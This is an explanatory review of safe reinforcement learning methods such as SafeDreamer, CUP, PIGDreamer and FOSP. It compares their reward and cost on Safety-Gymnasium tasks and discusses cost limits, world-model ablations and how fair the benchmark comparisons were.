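Huang and colleagues also made the constraint stricter for this variant. They apply the limit to the sum of the estimated cost returns over the steps of an imagined sequence, not their average. With 15 steps and a limit of 2, the average must be below about 0.13.

Planning at every step and training a policy in advance each did better on a different task. On Push level 1, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box to push it quickly. The two planning variants struggled to find this technique, perhaps because they try a limited number of short plans. On Button level 1, where obstacles move, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues suggest that searching at every step helps the robot respond to these movements, but they did not test either explanation separately.

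### Why the limit is 2 on vision tasks

An agent that aims at zero cost may still need a cost limit above zero, because the cost predictor and cost critic are slightly inaccurate and may give a small positive estimate even in a completely safe state. With a limit of zero, every plan could then fail the test, and OSRP would always fall back on the plan with the lowest predicted cost, regardless of reward. Huang and colleagues found that a limit of 2 led all three variants to nearly zero cost on vision tasks. BSRP-Lag also worked with a limit of zero on some tasks, but needed more data.

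On vector tasks, SafeDreamer does set the limit to zero. There, the world model reconstructs the sensor readings it expects, and SafeDreamer calculates the cost from them rather than using the cost predictor directly, so a safe plan can have a cost of exactly zero. The printed test would reject even this plan because it requires the cost to be strictly below the limit, so the code presumably accepts equality.

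Huang and colleagues trained BSRP-Lag on Point Goal level 1 for 8 million steps with different cost limits. Lower limits brought the cost closer to zero but tended to reduce the reward. On level 2, lower limits also reduced the cost.

### Which parts of the world model matter

Huang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system to see which ones kept the cost down. On Point Goal level 1, when they removed the reconstruction loss, which trains the model to reproduce its observations, the reward improved more slowly and the cost did not fall. One explanation is that hazards take up only part of an image and cause a cost only when the robot enters them, so a model trained mainly on reward and rare costs may leave them out unless it also has to reproduce the whole image.

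The result fits later work on DreamerV3. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) blocked different training signals from shaping the model's internal state on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, and less on the signals from predicting reward and value.

On Point Goal level 2, a larger code z reduced cost more, probably because a small code loses details about the obstacles. Huang and colleagues also varied the weight of unsafe steps in the cost predictor's training. A higher weight seemed to help, as expected when unsafe steps are rare, but they recommend tuning it for each environment. All these effects were measured on one or two navigation tasks, so their size could be quite different elsewhere.

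### Errors in the model and unsafe training data

SafeDreamer doesn't guarantee that the real cost stays within the limit. Its formal problem constrains the cost that the world model predicts, and no theorem bounds the difference between the predicted and real costs. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) write in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that world models before their own Dreamer 4 could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments.

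Searching through many plans can make such errors worse. Suppose 300 of the 500 sampled plans cross a hazard, and the model fails to predict the hazard in 1 per cent of those 300. Three unsafe plans then pass the test, and they may have the highest predicted returns, since the route through the hazard is often the shortest. OSRP reduces this risk by executing only the first action and planning again from a new observation, which may reveal the hazard in time. The cost critic is a weaker safeguard because it learns from the same world model and can reproduce its errors.

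Training also involves unsafe behaviour. SafeDreamer collects its first data with a random policy, before it has learned anything about hazards, so Huang and colleagues' claim that their agents behave safely from the beginning of training cannot apply to this data. The cost predictor also needs some examples of unsafe steps to recognise them.

Other researchers have tried to make this stage safer. CERL (As, Sukhija and Krause, 2024) uses pessimistic assumptions where its world model is uncertain, so that the policy stays safe while it learns. FOSP (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) first trains a policy on existing data and then fine-tunes it in the environment. VLM-SAFE (2025) applies DreamerV3 to driving and trains it on a fixed dataset. Existing data can replace the random start, but somebody still has to collect it, and it must include enough unsafe situations for the model to learn what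 to avoid.

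## Results on Safety-Gymnasium, from the authors and from other groups

### SafeDreamer's own tests

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer mainly on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the agent sees only camera images: Goal levels 1 and 2, Push level 1 and Button level 1 with the Point robot, and Goal level 1 with the Car robot. They trained each agent for 2 million steps and ran each experiment five times.

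Three of the baselines also learn a model of the environment and account for cost. LAMBDA, from 2022, adds a Lagrangian penalty to the first version of Dreamer and uses Bayesian methods to represent uncertainty in its world model. Safe SLAC, from the same year, learns a compressed state from images and applies a Lagrangian penalty, but it neither plans nor trains on imagined sequences. MBPPO-Lag trains PPO-Lagrangian using eight learned models. It takes only vectors as input, so it appears only in the vector tests.

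On the vision tasks, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3 per cent less cost, although both methods had a cost limit of 2. Safe SLAC's cost fell and then levelled off. On Point Goal level 1 and Point Push level 1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost. OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag on Button, and BSRP-Lag did best on Push.

Huang and colleagues present these results as learning curves and normalised averages, but they give raw scores for some extra tests of BSRP-Lag. In FormulaOne, a harder vision task in Safety-Gymnasium, the robot has to reach a goal on a racetrack without hitting barriers or fences. BSRP-Lag had a return of 25.3 and a cost of 0.43, against 32.2 and 56.4 for DreamerV3, so its return was about a fifth lower and its cost was close to zero. In Car-Racing, where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, it had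 a return of 763 and a cost of 0.04, against 775 and 580 for DreamerV3. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all 10 test drives at an average cost of 2.2, while PPO with a penalty in its reward arrived 72 per cent of the time at a cost of 14.1. Training and testing in MetaDrive used the same road, with other vehicles in new positions each time.

Another baseline, MPC:sim, plans with the real simulator, so its predictions are perfect, but it still had difficulty meeting the safety constraints on Button level 1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a cost critic. That is probably only part of the reason, because plain OSRP doesn't use a cost critic to choose actions either. MPC:sim also had no reward critic, and it sampled 150 plans per round instead of 500 because running the simulator takes a lot of computation.

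### How fair the tests were

The most important choice was to run the other methods at a cost limit of 2 instead of the customary 25. Using an equal limit is fair in principle, since a method allowed a cost of 25 will naturally incur more than one allowed 2. But the published settings of these methods assume a limit of 25, and some of the methods perform poorly with a lower one.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) ran PPO-Lagrangian at both limits in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. On Car Goal level 1, the lower limit cut its return from 18.4 to 3.5 and its cost from 30.5 to 7.5. On Point Goal level 2, Push level 1 and Button level 1, its return was lower under the lower limit, but its cost was slightly higher, between 34 and 44. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 is therefore a weak baseline, and beating it is not strong evidence for SafeDreamer.

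SafeDreamer also had some advantages on the two vector tasks, Point Goal and Car Goal at level 1. Its limit there was 0, and the other methods' limit was 2. Huang and colleagues also changed the state inputs to make them easier for a world model to learn. All methods used the same settings, but a method without a world model has less to gain from this change. On the vision tasks, they added a rear camera view to give planning methods more information.

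Huang and colleagues made other changes that probably helped the competing methods. They gave the model-free methods larger networks, with four hidden layers of 512 units instead of two of 64. They also made Safe SLAC repeat each action four times instead of twice, because they had seen similar changes help LAMBDA and SafeDreamer on vision tasks.

Yaodong Yang's group built both Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, the library that supplied five of the model-free baselines. Independent tests are therefore more valuable, although the code for LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and MBPPO-Lag came from the developers of those methods.

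### Later tests of SafeDreamer

Latyshev and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with their method, SPOWL, on seven tasks. The agents received vectors of lidar and robot-motion readings and trained for 5 million steps. Cao and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with FOSP on five tasks with camera images. They trained the OSRP version of SafeDreamer for only 0.5 million steps in the environment. FOSP trained for a million steps on existing data, then for the same 0.5 million steps in the environment. Each cell below gives the return, then the cost.

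| Task | SafeDreamer (vectors) | SPOWL (vectors) | OSRP (images) | FOSP (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 20.1 / 0.6 | 21.5 / 0.2 |
| Point Goal 2 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 13.0 / 1.7 | 13.5 / 0.23 |
| Point Push 1 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 8.1 / 0.7 | 13.2 / 0.1 |
| Point Button 1 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 12.4 / 5.5 | 18.1 / 2.1 |
| Car Goal 1 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 | – | – |
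| Car Goal 2 | – | – | 11.2 / 0.34 | 14.5 / 0.07 |
| Doggo Goal 1 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 | – | – |
| Ant Goal 1 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 | – | – |

With vector inputs, SafeDreamer had almost no cost on five of the seven tasks, but its return was less than half of SPOWL's on six. On Button, Doggo and Ant its return was close to zero, so its low cost there doesn't show that it can do those tasks safely. On the two tasks where its cost was higher, the cost varied a lot between runs. On Push, the average was 7.3 and the spread was 10.4, as would happen if two of three runs had no cost and the third had a cost of 22.

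Latyshev and colleagues explain that SafeDreamer scored 0.2 on Ant because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and an Ant episode can end sooner, so it could not begin to collect data. Its world model also trains on sequences of 16 steps. The score therefore doesn't show how well SafeDreamer could control an Ant robot once it had enough data. No similar technical problem explains its failure on Doggo.

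The fixed safety test in SafeDreamer's planner may be one reason for the weak reward. SPOWL also plans, but only three steps ahead, and it compares each plan with what its trained policy would do instead of with a fixed limit. When Latyshev and colleagues put a fixed limit on the predicted cost of SPOWL's short plans, they needed a very low limit to keep the agent safe, which greatly reduced its reward. OSRP uses the same kind of test. However, these experiments used SPOWL's world model, and Latyshev and colleagues do not say which SafeDreamer variant they ran.

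SPOWL's world model also does not reconstruct its observations. Adding reconstruction lowered SPOWL's reward and made it no safer, whereas SafeDreamer's cost did not fall without reconstruction. The difference in inputs may explain this, because SPOWL's lidar readings already give the distance to the hazards.

Cao and colleagues report much better results for SafeDreamer. On Point Goal level 1, OSRP earned 20.1 from images, against 12.0 in the vector test, with a tenth of the training. Its cost was below 2 on every task except Button, where it was 5.5. This supports the claim that SafeDreamer reaches nearly zero cost on static tasks, even with less training than Huang and colleagues used. The agent may have needed more training on Button, which has moving obstacles.

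In tests by Cao and colleagues, SafeDreamer earned less reward than DreamerV3. DreamerV3 earned 25.8 on Point Goal level 1 and 14.6 on Push, while SafeDreamer's OSRP version earned 20.1 and 8.1. That comparison is uneven because DreamerV3 first trained on existing data and OSRP did not. But a version of SafeDreamer with the same pretraining still earned less than DreamerV3, at 19.2 and 10.3.

Learning from a fixed dataset was not enough to make this version safe from the first episode. When it began training in the environment, its cost was between 0.7 and 17.8, depending on the task. By the end, its cost was 0.12 or less on three tasks, 0.3 on Point Goal level 2 and 4.5 on Button. FOSP, which extends SafeDreamer, had the same problem, with an initial cost of 18.1 on Push.

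Cao and colleagues also tried FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. After fine-tuning on three unfamiliar set-ups, the arm succeeded in 50 to 65 per cent of attempts and violated the safety constraint in 20 to 30 per cent, down from 50 to 60 per cent before fine-tuning. These figures come from 20 attempts per task and concern FOSP, not SafeDreamer, but they are far from the near-zero costs in simulation.

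### PIGDreamer: extra information during training

A camera shows only part of the scene, so an agent may not know about a hazard behind it. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses extra information during training, such as the exact positions of the hazards and the robot's speed. It trains a second world model on this information and also gives this information to the critics. The finished agent relies on images alone. Dongchi Huang, who led this work, is a different person from Weidong Huang of SafeDreamer, but Chunhe Xia is an author of both papers.

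PIGDreamer earned more reward than SafeDreamer overall on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks and also kept its cost low, in tests with three runs, 4 million steps and a cost limit of 2. It did not do better on Point Button level 1. Dongchi Huang and colleagues found that the extra information did not help there even when the agent could use it while acting, and they link this to the task's moving objects.

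The PIGDreamer paper reports the Safety-Gymnasium comparison as curves, but gives numbers for Guard, a separate benchmark. PIGDreamer's average return over three tasks was 10.7 and its average cost was 4.6, compared with 4.5 and 4.2 for SafeDreamer. More than half of the difference in return comes from one task, in which an Ant robot has to avoid eight hazards. In another Ant task, SafeDreamer had a return of 10.7 and a cost of 0.93, so its failure on Ant Goal in Safety-Gymnasium was not due to a general inability to control four-legged robots.

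PIGDreamer's own scores are not very stable. For Point Button level 1, one table in the paper lists a return of 9.6 and a cost of 12.5, and another lists 6.0 and 2.0. The first cost is about six times the limit of 2 and the second is at the limit, so the claim of nearly zero cost depends on which table is used. The paper also compares PIGDreamer with model-free results from SafePO, where the limit was 25. This is the opposite of the problem in the SafeDreamer tests, because the model-free methods were not trained to reduce their cost to 2.

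### CUP on Safety-Gymnasium

CUP's results on Safety-Gymnasium are much weaker than those in its own paper. Ji and colleagues tested it in SafePO, their own library, with several random seeds and a limit of 25. It stayed within the limit on all six velocity tasks, in which a robot should run forward without going too fast. On two of these, Ant and Hopper, it also had the highest return of the safe methods, though by less than 1 per cent.

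CUP's average cost was within the limit on 17 of the 40 navigation tasks, compared with 25 for PPO-Lagrangian and 15 for CPO. Some of CUP's failures were severe. It had a cost of 137 and a return of 0.7 on Car Button level 1, and a cost of 163 and a return of 1.0 on Point Goal level 2. Unconstrained PPO, which ignores safety, had a similar cost on Point Goal level 2, 159, but a return of 26.4.

Readers could miss this in the paper's main results table, which divides each cost by the cost limit and each return by PPO's return. The cost of 137 appears there as 5.50. CUP's return of 2.32 on Point Push level 1 means that it earned more than twice as much as PPO, although the number looks poor.

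The contrast with the original Safety Gym experiments is large:

| Task | CUP paper, Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 23.7 / 24.7 | 12.0 / 18.2 |
| Point Button 1 | 19.5 / 26.7 | 4.7 / 31.4 |
| Car Goal 1 | 27.4 / 30.8 | 6.4 / 15.7 |
| Car Button 1 | 12.1 / 29.4 | 0.7 / 137.5 |

The cause of CUP's lower returns in Safety-Gymnasium is unclear. The robots' physics had changed, which made an exact match unlikely, but PPO had returns between 15.7 and 32.6 on these four tasks there, so returns as high as CUP's original ones were still possible. Bias against CUP is not a plausible explanation, since Jiaming Ji helped lead both papers. Among other differences, the new tests used 20,000 steps of data per update and the old ones used 5,000.

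Belouadah and colleagues, an unrelated group, later got similar results when they ran CUP in OmniSafe to compare it with CSPO. They used a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, and reported interquartile means over the last 100 rounds of training, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On Point Button, CUP had a return of 3.6 and a cost of 30.1, close to the SafePO result. CSPO had a return of 10.2 and a cost of 24.4, and PPO-Lagrangian had 9.1 and 24.1. On the Ant velocity task, CUP had a return of 2,840 and a cost of 26.6, compared with 3,232 and 24.5 for CSPO.

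Belouadah and colleagues suggest that projection methods such as CUP may lose reward because they mainly enforce the cost limit. This explanation does not fit the two results above, where CUP lost reward and also exceeded the limit. The delay in CUP's multiplier is a more natural explanation for the excess cost, but PPO-Lagrangian has a similar delay and did better on both tasks.

Each of the comparisons with SPOWL, FOSP, PIGDreamer and CSPO comes from the group that developed the new method. Researchers usually know their own method best and have more reason to tune it. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, chose CSPO's main setting separately for navigation and locomotion. The weak CUP scores from Ji and colleagues are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because they were not promoting a new algorithm in that paper.

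### CUP and SafeDreamer side by side

Neither the CUP paper nor the SafeDreamer paper compares the two methods, and none of the later studies described here runs both. Huang and colleagues could have included CUP fairly easily, since it is in OmniSafe, the library they used for other baselines.

CUP and SafeDreamer can be compared indirectly through PPO-Lagrangian, which Ji and colleagues ran alongside CUP and Latyshev and colleagues ran alongside SafeDreamer. Both groups used vector inputs and gave PPO-Lagrangian a limit of 25. If PPO-Lagrangian's scores are similar in both studies, the two sets of results are roughly comparable.

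| Task | CUP | PPO-Lagrangian, tested with CUP | PPO-Lagrangian, tested with SafeDreamer | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 12.0 / 18.2 | 12.5 / 37.6 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Point Button 1 | 4.7 / 31.4 | 5.8 / 33.0 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Car Goal 1 | 6.4 / 15.7 | 14.6 / 9.8 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Doggo Goal 1 | 0.2 / 22.5 | 2.0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 1.1 / 0 |
| Ant Goal 1 | 28.0 / 33.3 | 21.3 / 23.6 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 0.2 / 0 |

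PPO-Lagrangian's returns on the Point and Car tasks are fairly close between the two sets of results, but its costs differ more. On the Point and Car Goal tasks, CUP and SafeDreamer had almost the same return, and SafeDreamer had a lower cost. On Button, CUP earned more but exceeded the cost limit, while SafeDreamer stayed within the limit but earned almost nothing. The Ant row is not usable because PPO-Lagrangian's return differs by a factor of four between the two sets and SafeDreamer could not collect data.

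Even the Goal rows do not show that SafeDreamer is the better method, because CUP's cost limit was 25 and it stayed below that on both tasks. With a limit of 2, CUP would probably have incurred less cost, but it might also have lost much of its return, as PPO-Lagrangian did.
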